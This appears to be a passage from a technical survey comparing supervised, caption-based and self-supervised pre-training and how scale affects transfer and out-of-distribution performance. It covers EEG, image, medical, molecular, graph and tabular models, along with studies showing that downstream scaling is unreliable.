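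This seems to conflict with the finding that pre-training helps most when labels are scarce. *Benchmarking EEG Foundation Models at Scale* (2026) also reports that the benefit of pre-training over training the same architecture from scratch became larger and more consistent as the amount of labelled data increased. One possible reason is that EEG features need more adjustment to suit a new task, which a small dataset does not allow.

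The same benchmark, which covers 30 pre-trained models and 57 tasks, found no consistent relation between model size and performance, but performance improved steadily with more pre-training data when the architecture stayed the same. *Promises & Perils of EEG Foundation Models* (2026) found that neither size, data nor computing power predicted how much published models gained from pre-training. However, *OmniEEG-Bench* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that larger models and those pre-trained on more datasets tended to rank better under linear probing.

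The last two results can both be true because *OmniEEG-Bench* ranks models by their final performance, while *Promises & Perils* subtracts the performance of the same architecture before pre-training. A larger model can rank higher without having gained more from pre-training if its architecture produces more useful features with random weights. Published models also differ in many ways besides size, so neither comparison shows the effect of enlarging a particular model.

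*Taming foundation model with invariance-oriented pre-training for broad-spectrum EEG analysis* (2026) varied the amount of pre-training data for one model. More data clearly improved performance on target tasks, most of all when data was scarce. The gains were smaller on Mumtaz2016, which was recorded much like the pre-training data, and the paper concludes that more data is especially useful for unfamiliar recordings. This would fit the self-supervised results on ECGs, but the gains on Mumtaz2016 may also have been smaller because a familiar dataset leaves less room for improvement.

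## Self-supervision, class labels and captions compared on images

The ECG networks learned either from diagnoses or from the recordings themselves. Image networks can also learn from captions, which accompany many pictures on the web. People write both captions and class labels, but they don't write captions to serve as training targets, so researchers call learning from captions weak supervision.

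### How each signal trains a network

A class label is one choice from a fixed list, while a caption can mention several objects, name a car model or repeat the words on a sign. In CLIP, the best-known caption method, one network turns each image into a feature vector and another does the same for each caption. For image i in a batch of n image–caption pairs, the loss is

L_i = −log( exp(s_ii/τ) / Σ_j exp(s_ij/τ) )

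- s_ij is the similarity between image i and caption j.
- τ is a temperature, which sets how much differences in similarity matter.
- The sum runs over all n captions in the batch.

The loss is low when an image is much more similar to its own caption than to the other captions in the batch. CLIP applies it from captions to images too. With 32,768 pairs in a batch, picking the right caption takes up to 15 bits of information, about as much as one of JFT's 18,000 class labels can carry. Details that captions rarely mention, such as the distance to a wall, hardly affect the loss.

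DINO, a self-supervised method, uses two versions of one network, a student and a teacher. They receive different crops of the same image, and the student learns to predict the teacher's output. The teacher's weights are a running average of the student's. DINO's successor, DINOv2, also hides patches of the image from the student and trains it to predict the teacher's output for them. A masked autoencoder (MAE) hides patches too, but it has no teacher and predicts the missing pixels.

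The studies below report either accuracy under shift (accuracy on unfamiliar-looking pictures of the same classes) or performance on a new task. They do not rank the methods by OOD loss, and CLIP's and DINO's loss values are not comparable.

### Scale and data in earlier studies

Djolonga, Yung and colleagues (2020) found in *On Robustness and Transferability of Convolutional Neural Networks* that increasing both network size and the amount of training data made image classifiers considerably more robust to distribution shift.

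In *The Role of Pre-training Data in Transfer Learning*, Entezari, Wortsman and colleagues (2023) compared the accuracy on new tasks of models pre-trained with class labels, captions or image-only contrastive matching, using seven pre-training datasets and nine target datasets. The choice of pre-training data mattered most when there were few labelled target images. Image-only matching transferred better than matching images with captions. Pre-training on captioned web images took about 2,000 times as much data to transfer as well as supervised pre-training on ImageNet.

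### CLIP and self-supervision on the same two billion images

Published CLIP and DINO networks differ in much more than their training signal. *Data or Language Supervision* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports that, counting repeats, the original CLIP processed 12.8 billion images from the web and the original DINO processed 384 million from ImageNet. If CLIP is better at reading signs, this could be because it learned from captions or just because web images contain more signs. Separating these explanations requires comparing the two methods on the same images.

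Fan, Tong and colleagues (2025) made this comparison in *Scaling Language-Free Visual Representation Learning*, using two billion image–caption pairs from MetaCLIP, an open reproduction of CLIP's data. They trained CLIP networks on the pairs and DINOv2 networks, which they call Web-DINO, on the images alone. They used five network sizes for each method, from one to seven billion parameters.

Their main test was visual question answering, a new task for both methods. They froze each image network, connected it to a language model with eight billion parameters, and fine-tuned the language model to answer questions about pictures. The 16 benchmarks form four equally weighted groups. The table gives the average score over all of them and the scores for two of the groups, calculated from the published results. The "text" group covers reading text and charts, and the "visual" group covers questions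 that depend on visual detail, such as where objects are.

| Parameters | Web-DINO, average | CLIP, average | Web-DINO, text | CLIP, text | Web-DINO, visual | CLIP, visual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 49.0 | 52.3 | 23.3 | 36.5 | 55.6 | 54.2 |
| 2 billion | 50.8 | 53.0 | 26.8 | 36.1 | 56.4 | 55.0 |
| 3 billion | 51.7 | 53.2 | 28.3 | 36.8 | 58.7 | 55.4 |
| 5 billion | 52.8 | 52.5 | 30.2 | 34.9 | 59.8 | 54.8 |
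| 7 billion | 53.9 | 53.0 | 31.4 | 35.3 | 61.5 | 55.4 |

Web-DINO improved steadily with size and overtook CLIP between three and five billion parameters, while CLIP hardly improved. At seven billion parameters, Web-DINO led by six points on visual detail, but CLIP still led by four on text. The two were close on general questions and on questions that need background knowledge.

The difference in the averages is small enough for noise to matter. On MathVista, one of the 16 benchmarks, the CLIP networks scored between 11.8 and 20.1, with no clear relation to size. A swing that large moves the overall average by half a point, more than Web-DINO's lead at five billion parameters. But excluding MathVista doesn't move the crossover, and it slightly increases Web-DINO's lead at seven billion parameters, to about one point.

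### More images, and different images

Fan and colleagues also increased the training of the largest Web-DINO network from one billion to eight billion images. The collection has two billion images, so the longest run went through it four times. The average score rose from 51.0 to 55.2, and most of the gain came from reading text and charts, where the score rose from 26.7 to 39.4. With eight billion images, Web-DINO matched a CLIP network of the same size on these tasks. Its score on visual detail peaked at two billion images and then fell by about two points.

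To find out why a network trained without captions learned to read text in images, they used a small vision-language model to pick out images that contain charts, tables or documents, which made up 1.3% of the collection. A Web-DINO network with two billion parameters scored 40.4 on the text group when trained on these images for about 77 passes, compared with 26.8 when trained on the whole collection. CLIP scored 36.1, but it was not trained on the filtered set, so the experiment doesn't show which method would do better with those images. It does show that a better choice of images can make up for a lack of captions.

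The choice of images also affected whether larger networks helped. When Fan and colleagues trained Web-DINO on ImageNet, the average score stayed between 46.0 and 46.4 as the network grew from one to five billion parameters. *Two Global Crops Suffice* (2026) similarly reports that a larger DINOv2 network trained on ImageNet classified images no better than smaller ones, and that three times as much training did not help it find matching parts of different objects. Someone who tested self-supervision only on ImageNet could easily conclude that it does not scale.

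MAE networks trained on the two billion web images also improved with size, from 49.2 to 51.5, so the steady improvement was not specific to DINOv2.

### Did CLIP really reach a limit?

The two methods use different amounts of computing even when trained on the same images. DINOv2 typically uses ten crops of each image, or about 900 patches, while a single view at the size CLIP used has about 256. Fan and colleagues also used one published recipe per method for all network sizes, which may have been a poor fit for large CLIP networks.

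The test may also have favoured Web-DINO, because the language model received features only from the last layer. *TIPSv2* (Cao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that the last layers of caption-trained networks often specialise in matching whole images to text and lose local detail. CLIP might have scored higher on visual detail with features from an earlier layer. The experiment is therefore good evidence that captions are not necessary for visual question answering, but weaker evidence that CLIP cannot improve beyond three billion parameters.

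### How the probe changes the trend

Fan and colleagues found that scale helped less on older vision tasks, and sometimes hurt. The table gives results for the seven-billion-parameter Web-DINO network on three tasks that are new to it. ADE20K is a segmentation dataset, scored by how much the predicted regions overlap the true ones. The stronger segmentation probe combines several layers and image scales. NYUv2 tests how well distances in rooms are estimated, and lower error is better.

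| Images seen | ImageNet accuracy | ADE20K, simple probe | ADE20K, stronger probe | NYUv2 error, one layer | NYUv2 error, four layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 billion | 86.0% | 49.1 | 54.7 | 0.380 | 0.339 |
| 4 billion | 86.3% | 47.4 | 54.7 | 0.416 | 0.363 |
| 8 billion | 86.5% | 42.1 | 52.6 | 0.491 | 0.376 |

Longer training raised ImageNet accuracy slightly but made the features worse for segmentation and distance estimation. This decline was much smaller when the probe could use several layers, so the network probably still contained much of the spatial information in earlier layers.

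Whether larger networks seemed better also depended on the probe. With two billion training images, increasing the network from two to seven billion parameters lowered the ADE20K score from 50.6 to 49.1 with the simple probe but raised it from 52.3 to 54.7 with the stronger one.

On these tasks, Fan and colleagues compared Web-DINO with a released MetaCLIP network, which was smaller but had processed 12.8 billion pairs in training. Web-DINO was slightly ahead on ImageNet and further ahead on segmentation (42.1 against 38.0 with the simple probe). This comparison is less controlled than the one on question answering.

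### The same comparison on ten million images

In a smaller controlled experiment, Liu and colleagues trained one CLIP and one DINO network on the same ten million web images, with the same architecture, number of passes and learning rate. Both networks were Vision Transformers with about 86 million parameters. The table gives the accuracy of linear probes.

| Test | Kind of measurement | CLIP | DINO |
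|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | New task | 65.8% | 66.4% |
| Car models | New task | 74.7% | 54.1% |
| Bird species | New task | 52.3% | 43.0% |
| Flowers | New task | 78.7% | 80.7% |
| New photographs of ImageNet classes | Accuracy under shift | 53.0% | 53.5% |
| New photographs of CIFAR-10 classes | Accuracy under shift | 82.8% | 86.0% |

CLIP was far better at telling car models apart, perhaps because captions often name the car's model. It had no such advantage on flowers, so captions do not help with every fine distinction.

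Captions did not make the network more robust either. Both networks lost about 13 points between ImageNet and new photographs of the same classes. Liu and colleagues conclude that the amount of data determines robustness, but their controlled experiment cannot show this because they trained on only one amount. New photographs of the same classes are also a milder shift than sketches or cartoons.

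When both networks were connected to a language model, CLIP led by 7.5 points on questions about text in pictures, but the two were within 0.3 points of each other on general questions, reasoning, and documents and charts. Replacing CLIP's loss with a variant, or its text network with a large pre-trained language model, did not improve the average score.

Both controlled studies found that captions help smaller networks read text. Fan and colleagues saw the gap narrow with larger networks and more images, which the other study could not show because it used a single network size and dataset. The studies disagree about charts and documents. CLIP had a clear lead among Fan and colleagues' one-billion-parameter networks but not in the other study, perhaps because neither method learned enough about documents from only ten million training images.

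### DINOv3 under distribution shift

In *DINOv3*, Siméoni, Vo and colleagues (2025) trained a self-supervised network with seven billion parameters on about 1.7 billion images from public Instagram posts and on smaller image collections. They then trained linear probes on ImageNet and tested them on unfamiliar pictures of the same classes. Every column of scores below except the first gives accuracy under shift. ImageNet-A and ObjectNet contain deliberately difficult photographs.

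| Network | Training signal | ImageNet | Artistic versions | Sketches | ImageNet-A | ObjectNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-22B | Class labels | 89.5% | 94.3% | not given | 83.8% | 74.3% |
| Perception Encoder | Captions | 89.3% | 92.2% | 71.9% | 89.0% | 80.2% |
| SigLIP 2 | Captions | 89.1% | 92.2% | 71.8% | 84.6% | 78.6% |
| Web-DINO | Images only | 85.9% | 75.6% | 64.0% | 71.6% | 69.7% |
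| DINOv2 | Images only | 87.3% | 81.1% | 65.4% | 81.7% | 66.4% |
| DINOv3 | Images only | 88.4% | 91.1% | 71.3% | 86.9% | 79.0% |

DINOv3 nearly matches the best caption-trained network in every column. It has the lowest error of the caption-trained and self-supervised networks on images with artificial corruptions such as noise and blur. ViT-22B, trained on billions of labelled images from JFT, is ahead on artistic versions and behind on the difficult photographs. Its scores come from another study with a slightly different test procedure, so small differences mean little.

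These networks also differ in size, data and length of training. The caption-trained networks in the table learned from more than 40 billion image–caption pairs. DINOv3 learned from fewer images, but Siméoni and colleagues grouped similar images to balance the collection, searched for images resembling those in standard datasets, and added ImageNet itself, which supplied a tenth of the training batches. The table shows that a network can be robust without labels or captions, but because of these differences it doesn't show which training signal works best with equal resources.

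In a separate experiment on image selection, Siméoni and colleagues trained the same kind of network for a shorter time on the unselected images and on the final mixture. The mixture raised accuracy from 84.8% to 87.2% on ImageNet, from 70.3% to 72.8% on ObjectNet, and from 70.1% to 87.0% on a new task, identifying plant and animal species. Changing only the images can therefore affect accuracy more than many of the differences between training signals do.

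### Segmentation, distance and landmarks

Self-supervised networks lead most clearly on tasks that require information about individual parts of an image. The next table gives results for the same frozen networks on three new tasks. The landmark score measures how well a network finds other photographs of the same building.

| Network | Training signal | ADE20K segmentation | NYUv2 distance error | Oxford landmarks |
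|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perception Encoder | Captions | 38.9 | 0.590 | 32.7 |
| SigLIP 2 | Captions | 42.7 | 0.494 | 25.1 |
| Web-DINO | Images only | 42.7 | 0.466 | 31.2 |
| DINOv2 | Images only | 49.5 | 0.372 | 58.2 |
| DINOv3 | Images only | 55.9 | 0.309 | 60.7 |

Web-DINO does no better than SigLIP 2 on segmentation and worse than the much smaller DINOv2 on all three tasks, so self-supervision alone is not enough to produce good local features.

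Siméoni and colleagues found that large networks lose local detail during long training. In their own run, segmentation got worse after about 200,000 steps, although ImageNet accuracy kept rising. They corrected this with Gram anchoring, which adds the loss

‖X_S·X_Sᵀ − X_G·X_Gᵀ‖²

X_S contains the current network's feature vectors for all patches of an image, and X_G contains those from an earlier copy of the network. Each product lists the similarities between all pairs of patches. The features can still change, but patches that were dissimilar must stay dissimilar. With this loss and sharper images for the earlier copy, the ADE20K score rose from 50.3 to 55.7, while ImageNet accuracy stayed near 88%. The earlier decline therefore came from a fixable fault in training rather than a limit of self-supervision.

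*Technical Report for the ICRA 2026 GOOSE 2D Fine-Grained Semantic Segmentation Challenge* (2026) compares a network pre-trained on class labels with a self-supervised one, DINOv3, at segmenting outdoor scenes. After fine-tuning on the target task, the supervised network, with three billion parameters, scored 66.1%, and the DINOv3 network, with 840 million, scored 74.7%. The two networks have different architectures and learned from different images, so labels may explain only part of the difference. The report also compares networks of the same size with different pre-training and attributes the whole 4.7-point spread in their scores to the pre-training, but that includes the choice of images as well as the objective.

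### Masked pixels and the choice of test

Yang, Li and colleagues (2025) suspect in *In Pursuit of Pixel Supervision for Visual Pre-training* that DINOv2 and DINOv3 owe some of their success to training images chosen to resemble the benchmarks. They trained Pixio, an improved masked autoencoder, on two billion web images with much less selection. On NYUv2, with a frozen network and a strong prediction layer, Pixio's error was 0.268, compared with 0.320 for a somewhat larger DINOv3 network.

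To measure performance under shift, they also fine-tuned both networks on computer-generated scenes and tested them on unfamiliar datasets. Pixio had lower relative error on outdoor photographs from one dataset (0.075 against 0.081) but higher error on KITTI, a set of driving scenes (0.083 against 0.081), and on scenes from an animated film (0.535 against 0.393). They attribute the result on driving scenes to the many street images in the DINO networks' pre-training data.

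The choice of prediction layer could reverse a ranking. On KITTI, with the networks frozen, DINOv3 had a lower error than the original MAE when both used the strong prediction layer (2.39 against 2.74), but a higher error when both used a linear one (4.94 against 4.42).

### Changing one factor at a time

*Scalable Patch-Level Self-Supervised Learning* (Seitzer, Oquab and colleagues, 2026) introduces JEM, a newer self-supervised method. JEM trains only on matching patches from different crops, while DINOv2 also compares whole images. Additional losses keep the network from giving the same features to all images or to all patches within one image. The researchers also retrained DINOv2 networks in the same setup for the comparisons below.

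| Change | ImageNet accuracy | ADE20K segmentation |
|---|---|---|
| From ImageNet-22k to 140 million selected images (DINOv2, 1 billion parameters) | 86.5% → 86.9% | 50.0 → 50.5 |
| From 1 to 7 billion parameters (DINOv2, 140 million images) | 86.9% → 87.7% | 50.5 → 51.9 |
| From DINOv2 to JEM (7 billion parameters, 140 million images) | 87.7% → 86.9% | 51.9 → 54.4 |

The new objective improved segmentation more than a sevenfold increase in network size did, but it slightly reduced ImageNet accuracy. The larger DINOv2 network also processed about a third more training patches, so even the middle row does not perfectly isolate the effect of size.

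The dataset's small effect is misleading because both collections suit these benchmarks. Web-DINO, which also has seven billion parameters and uses the DINOv2 method, scored 87.5% on ImageNet but only 42.2 on ADE20K in the same tests. It learned from less carefully selected web images and trained about four times as long, and either difference could have lowered its segmentation score.

JEM slightly exceeded DINOv3 on a harder form of segmentation that also separates individual objects (27.3 against 27.0 on one dataset and 23.9 against 21.6 on another). JEM used a twelfth as many images and had no further training stage like Gram anchoring. DINOv3 was better on ordinary ADE20K segmentation and on ImageNet.

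### Using captions and self-supervision together

Captions and self-supervision can also help each other. Cao and colleagues trained CLIP on captioned web images, then trained it again on the same images with an added self-supervised loss. For this loss, the network predicts a teacher network's features for every patch, hidden or visible.

| Test on a new task | Captions only | Captions and self-supervision |
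|---|---|---|
| ADE20K segmentation | 35.7 | 42.8 |
| NYUv2 distance error | 0.571 | 0.434 |
| ImageNet, by nearest neighbours | 73.5% | 78.7% |
| Finding the right caption for an image | 52.2% | 58.1% |

The added loss improved even caption matching, the task CLIP is directly trained on. Part of the gain may come from the extra compute that the added loss requires.

Their full method, TIPSv2, also uses richer computer-written captions. At the largest size the two families share, TIPSv2 was much better than DINOv3 at finding captions for photographs (73.5% against 63.7%) and slightly better at estimating distance, while DINOv3 was better at segmentation (54.9 against 51.4). Both networks had learned from larger ones, but DINOv3's teacher had six times as many parameters as TIPSv2's and was trained on 15 times as many images. DINOv3 was trained to match images with text only after its image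 features were fixed, which probably explains much of its lower caption score.

### Medical images

Medical scans differ from web photographs in appearance and task, and they rarely appear on the web with captions. Cherti and Jitsev (2021), in *Effect of Pre-Training Scale on Intra- and Inter-Domain Full and Few-Shot Transfer Learning for Natural and Medical X-Ray Chest Images*, studied supervised pre-training on both kinds of image. On large X-ray datasets, big networks pre-trained on ImageNet-21k did as well as or better than networks pre-trained on the largest available collection of X-rays. On small X-ray datasets, more pre-training on photographs brought no visible gain. Scale could therefore make up for the difference between photographs and X-rays, but only with plenty of target data. Because all the pre-training used labels, the study does not compare labels with captions or self-supervision.

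*Comparative analysis of supervised and self-supervised learning* compares the two on small, imbalanced medical datasets. It notes that self-supervision has done better in medical imaging when pre-training was large-scale. In its own experiments with small training sets, supervised learning usually did better, even when only some of the images had labels. As with the ECG results, the better method depended on the amount of data, but in the opposite direction, since on several ECG tasks supervised pre-training did better only once there were many recordings.

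Self-supervision may fail on scans because of how it chooses crops. Methods that match crops rely on what Seitzer and colleagues call the multi-view assumption, that each view alone contains enough information for the target task. This is plausible for a photograph of a dog, where most crops show some of the dog. But a small tumour in the corner of an X-ray may appear in only one of the two crops. The crops then share no direct information about the tumour, so the matching loss does little to make the network represent it. Training on diagnosis labels does encourage the network to represent the tumour, provided the labels name the condition a doctor later wants to detect.

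## When in-distribution improvement hides stalled or worse transfer

On electrocardiograms, self-supervised networks kept improving on many tasks where supervised networks had nearly stopped improving. But on molecules and graphs, a self-supervised loss can keep falling while performance on the target tasks stalls or gets worse. More training data can also improve a supervised model's results on in-distribution data while harming its results on out-of-distribution data.

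### Chemical language models

Chemists can write a molecule as a string of symbols for its atoms and bonds, and a language model can learn from these strings much as it learns from text. In *How Well Do Large-Scale Chemical Language Models Transfer to Downstream Tasks?*, Sagawa and Kojima pre-trained Transformers to restore hidden tokens in such strings, then tested them on 36 tasks. In seven tasks, the models classified molecules, for example by whether they are active against HIV. In five, they predicted laboratory measurements, such as solubility, and in the other 24, they predicted properties calculated with quantum chemistry.

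They ran three series of experiments:

- Seven model sizes, from 60,000 to 204 million parameters, all trained on 42.4 billion tokens.
- Five amounts of data, from 0.7 to 42.4 billion tokens, with a model of 4.9 million parameters.
- One long run of the 4.9-million-parameter model, which made four passes over the full dataset and was tested every quarter of a pass.

Masked-token loss fell in all three series, both on held-out pre-training molecules and on molecules in the target datasets. OOD loss therefore scaled well when the inputs changed but the objective stayed the same.

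Predictions of the molecules' properties did not improve as reliably. For each task, Sagawa and Kojima calculated the rank correlation between pre-training loss and task error. A negative correlation means error tended to rise as the loss fell. The table counts the negative correlations among the 36 tasks.

| What increased | After fine-tuning | With a linear probe |
|---|---|---|
| Model size | 0 | 4 |
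| Pre-training data | 9 | 5 |
| Training time | 26 | 22 |

These counts come from the published list of correlations, which has 26 for fine-tuning and 22 for linear probing. The paper's main text instead gives 26 for linear probing.

Larger models usually performed better. On the HIV task, AUROC after fine-tuning rose from 0.60 for the smallest model to 0.84 for the largest. But predictions of a few calculated properties stopped improving early. For one measure of how molecules absorb light, the error was 0.0291 for the middle-sized model and 0.0302 for the largest.

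More data usually improved performance up to 2.7 billion tokens, but at 5.3 billion, average performance improved little or got worse. In the long training run, performance peaked before the model had finished its first pass over the data. Fine-tuned performance then levelled off, and probe performance tended to decline.

Every model in the data series made four passes over its dataset, so models with more data also trained for more steps. Longer training was harmful by itself, so it may explain part of the stalling that seems to come from extra molecules.

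The counts also need some care, because a rank correlation ignores the size of a change (a tiny but steady decline gives −1) and many of the quantum-chemistry tasks overlap. Four are closely related energies of the same molecules, and all four have the same correlation of −0.47 for training time after fine-tuning. The 12 other tasks are more varied, and on all 12 the fine-tuned error tended to rise with longer training.

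Sagawa and Kojima suggest that long training fits the model too closely to the pre-training objective. Restoring a hidden symbol mostly requires the grammar of the strings and common chemical patterns, which may help little in predicting toxicity. They could not explain why longer training hurt some tasks more than others. Dataset size, string length, class balance and molecular weight were not clearly connected to the correlations. They also tested longer training with only one small model, so a larger model might behave differently.

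### Self-supervised learning on graphs

A graph is a set of nodes joined by links, such as the atoms and bonds of a molecule or the people and replies in an online discussion. In *Do Neural Scaling Laws Exist on Graph Self-Supervised Learning?*, Ma, Mao and colleagues (2024) tested four self-supervised methods on graphs. Three were contrastive, and one restored masked features. The pre-training and target graphs came from the same dataset, so the target differed from pre-training only in its task.

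As the pre-training data increased from 10% to 100% of the training graphs, self-supervised loss on held-out graphs generally fell, most regularly for InfoGraph, a contrastive method that matches parts of a graph with the whole. But the performance of classifiers trained on the frozen features went up and down with no consistent gain, both on molecules and on discussion threads.

Adding layers gave a similar result. On a set of HIV-related molecules, a power law explained 99% of the variation in loss for each contrastive method. On the target task, predicting HIV activity, it explained 42% of the variation for InfoGraph and none for the other three methods. On discussion threads, the power law fitted target performance closely for all three contrastive methods, but performance improved only marginally, so a close fit does not show that scaling is worthwhile.

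One experiment suggests why the loss fell without helping the target task. Each layer in these networks combines a node's features with those of its neighbours, then transforms the result using learned weights. Ma and colleagues removed the learned transformation from every layer of InfoGraph except the last, and the loss curve hardly changed. The deeper networks had a lower loss mainly because information travelled further across the graph, which need not help with classification.

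The study covers only a tenfold range of data, and the networks in its data experiments had just two layers with 32 features each. Noise could easily hide slow improvement in such a small experiment. The results are good evidence against large improvements over this range, but they do not rule out improvement with much more data.

### Tables with up to ten million rows

In *On Data Scaling in Tabular ML*, Rubachev, Lazarev and Babenko (2026) studied supervised models trained directly on the task, mostly without pre-training. They used eight datasets, with tasks including predicting cooking times, weather, flight delays and bank fraud. They varied the training set from 10,000 to about ten million rows and kept the test sets fixed. The ID test rows came from the same period as the training rows and the OOD test rows from a later one, except in a search dataset, where the OOD rows came from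 a differently distributed set of queries.

Developers usually choose such a model's size, learning rate and stopping point by trying many settings and keeping the one that does best on validation data, which the model does not train on. Rubachev and colleagues compared two kinds of validation data, using the same training rows and number of trials for each. In-distribution (ID) validation used rows from the training period, and shifted validation used rows from a later period, just before the test period.

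The choice of validation data usually made little difference to OOD performance until training sets reached about a million rows. When settings were chosen using ID validation data, more training data kept improving ID performance but worsened OOD performance on several tasks. The effect was clearest for multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), plain networks of fully connected layers, on the weather, flight-delay and cooking-time tasks. LightGBM, a method that adds up many decision trees, was less sensitive, mostly showing smaller OOD gains or a mild decline.

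When developers chose settings using shifted validation data, OOD performance generally improved or levelled off as the training set grew, though this choice sometimes lowered ID performance. Whether extra data hurt OOD performance therefore depended on which model the developer selected after training on it.

In a sweep of 95,700 MLPs, ID and shifted validation data favoured different network sizes. Rubachev and colleagues tried 11 network widths, with 100 combinations of learning rate and weight decay for each. They then selected the best networks from the same training runs, once using ID data and once using shifted data. Larger networks did better on ID data, and their advantage grew with the training set, but on shifted data about 100,000 parameters were enough for the best performance on most datasets. Choosing the network size by ID performance would therefore often lead to a larger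 network that does no better on later data.

Adding training data can reduce error only slightly. With shifted validation, one MLP's error on cooking times fell by only 2.7% between 10,000 and nine million training rows. When the gain is this small, a slight increase in error from poor model selection could cancel most of the benefit of more data.

### Using shifted data for training or for selection

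A few labelled rows from the new period could also serve as training data. Rubachev and colleagues tested this with TabPFN, a pre-trained model for tables. It takes labelled and unlabelled rows together as input and predicts the missing labels without changing its weights.

They made the shift stronger by restricting the training rows. For weather, the training rows came only from late spring, the validation rows from June, and the test rows from July. Adding the June rows to TabPFN's input reduced its error considerably, especially when there were few spring rows. But with the June rows included, adding more spring rows could make the predictions worse again. The same happened with flight delays and cooking times.

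The validation rows were used only to choose the MLP's settings and stopping point. Its performance was generally more stable as the training set grew, and often improved. Increasing the validation set from 5,000 to 40,000 rows made little difference, so a fairly small shifted sample may be enough for model selection.

A large number of spring rows may outweigh the June rows in TabPFN's input, which could explain its decline. An MLP that stops training when its June error rises is partly protected from this. The experiment does not show that shifted data is always better used for selection, since the two models differ in many other ways. Rubachev and colleagues suggest that MLPs might also gain from retraining on the validation rows once their settings are chosen.

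### Accuracy on the wrong line

Miller and colleagues found that image models with higher ID accuracy usually have higher OOD accuracy. In *Accuracy on the wrong line*, Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2025) found that noisy labels combined with nuisance features can be enough to make this correlation negative. Nuisance features vary between examples but have nothing to do with the correct label.

An invented example shows how this can happen. A network learns to detect an illness from scans, half of which come from ill patients. Each scan has one speck of dust in one of a million possible positions. 1% of the training scans come from healthy patients but are labelled "ill". A network that must fit every training label can do so by memorising the positions of the specks on these mislabelled scans. It then classifies any scan with a speck in one of those positions as "ill", whatever else the scan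 shows.

Suppose a larger training set also makes the network better at detecting the real signs of illness, which raises its accuracy from 90% to 98%. A new scan from the same hospital rarely has a speck in a memorised position. A second hospital's dirty scanner leaves about 10,000 specks on every scan.

| | 1,000 training scans | 100,000 training scans |
|---|---|---|
| Memorised positions | 10 | 1,000 |
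| Accuracy at the first hospital | 90% | 98% |
| Memorised specks per scan at the second hospital | 0.1 | 10 |
| Healthy patients diagnosed as ill at the second hospital | 19% | over 99% |
| Accuracy at the second hospital | 86% | 50% |

The larger training set contains more wrong labels, so the network memorises more specks. This does little harm at the first hospital, where ID accuracy rises by eight points. At the second hospital, nearly every scan has at least one memorised speck, so the network classifies almost everyone as ill. A small sample of scans from the second hospital would reveal the problem, but validation scans from the first would not.

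Sanyal and colleagues show the effect on synthetic and real datasets, and report that shortcuts can also cause it. Rubachev and colleagues compare their tabular results with this work but did not test whether noisy labels caused the decline. A change in the relation between the inputs and the correct answer, for example between seasons, could produce the same pattern.

### Equal pre-training loss, different transfer

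Two models with the same pre-training loss can transfer differently. The loss depends only on a model's predictions, while a linear probe uses the model's internal features, and different features can produce the same predictions.

Liu, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream*, showed this with artificial text. Because they knew the rules that generated the text, they could calculate the lowest possible loss on masked tokens, which was 3.196 for text from one random grammar. The target tasks were to identify hidden grammatical categories at different positions in a sentence.

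One study compared an ordinary Transformer with one trained using an extra objective meant to worsen its transfer. It also tested a look-up table, a hypothetical model whose features are the correct probabilities of each token.

| Model | Pre-training loss | Accuracy, task A | Accuracy, task B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Transformer | 3.204 | 89.9% | 49.2% |
| Transformer trained to transfer badly | 3.206 | 83.1% | 42.3% |
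| Look-up table | 3.196 | 71.2% | 39.7% |

The two Transformers have the same architecture and almost the same loss, but their accuracy differs by about seven points on both tasks. The look-up table gives the right probability for every token, so its loss is perfect, but its features are the worst because a linear probe cannot easily recover the grammatical categories from those probabilities.

Transfer also differed between models when no one had tried to make it worse. On three artificial datasets, larger models had probe accuracy 2.0 to 6.9 points higher than smaller models with nearly the same loss. Accuracy also kept rising when training continued after the loss had converged.

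Liu and colleagues attribute these results to how flat the loss is around the final weights, meaning how little it changes when the weights change slightly. They measured flatness with the trace of the Hessian, which is the sum of the loss's second derivatives with respect to each weight. A smaller trace means a flatter loss. On a third task, the ordinary Transformer had a trace of 8.0 and an accuracy of 55.7%, compared with 19.3 and 50.2% for the one trained to transfer badly. They also proved, under simplifying assumptions, that the randomness of training on small batches moves the weights towards flatter regions once the loss has reached its minimum.

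This explanation did not hold for molecules. Sagawa and Kojima found that the trace fell almost steadily during pre-training, while performance on the target tasks levelled off, fluctuated or declined. The correlation between the trace and fine-tuned performance ranged from negative to positive across tasks.

The two studies also had conflicting results for longer training, which helped on artificial text but often hurt on molecules. One difference between them is that Liu and colleagues could generate unlimited new text and train until the loss was close to its minimum, while the chemical models made repeated passes over a fixed dataset and their loss was still falling. Liu and colleagues also used the same distribution for pre-training and the target tasks in two of their three artificial datasets. Their experiments therefore show that equal loss does not guarantee equal transfer, but not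 how large the differences are for real language models on unfamiliar data.

### How common failure is

The most widely cited estimate for language models comes from *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* by Lourie, Hu and Cho. They re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study, which had compared language models' task performance with their loss on validation text. In the best case, performance follows

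y = a·exp(c·x) + b

Here y is performance on the task, x is validation loss, and a, b and c are fitted constants. A plot of y against exp(c·x) is a straight line, which is easy to extrapolate to larger models.

Lourie and colleagues sorted the plots into six categories. They found a close, smooth fit to a straight line for 18 tasks, or 39%. The other 28 fell into five groups:

- Inverse: performance gets worse as validation loss falls.
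- Non-monotonic: performance changes direction.
- Noisy: there is a trend, but with a lot of scatter.
- Trendless: there is no clear relation.
- Breakthrough: performance stays low and then rises quickly.

The 39% is therefore the share of tasks on which performance improves predictably, not the share on which scaling helps, since models can also improve a great deal on noisy or breakthrough tasks. Sorting the tasks also involved judgement, because the paper gives no numerical threshold for a close fit.

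How performance on a task appears to scale can depend on the test setup as well as on the models. Lourie and colleagues compared ten tasks that appeared in two independent studies. Performance on CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday reasoning questions, was non-monotonic in one study and followed a clean curve in the other. The studies differed in the number of answer choices, among other things. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, one study showed no trend because its models covered too narrow a range of loss.

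The choice of validation text can reverse a comparison between training datasets. When HellaSwag performance was plotted against loss on C4 web pages, models trained on C4 and on RedPajama, a broader collection, followed the same curve. At the same loss on computer code, the C4 models looked much better on HellaSwag. RedPajama contains code, so its models can reach a low loss on code without being good at HellaSwag. On CoQA, a set of conversational questions, the RedPajama models looked better at the same C4 loss, and the C4 models looked better at the same code loss.

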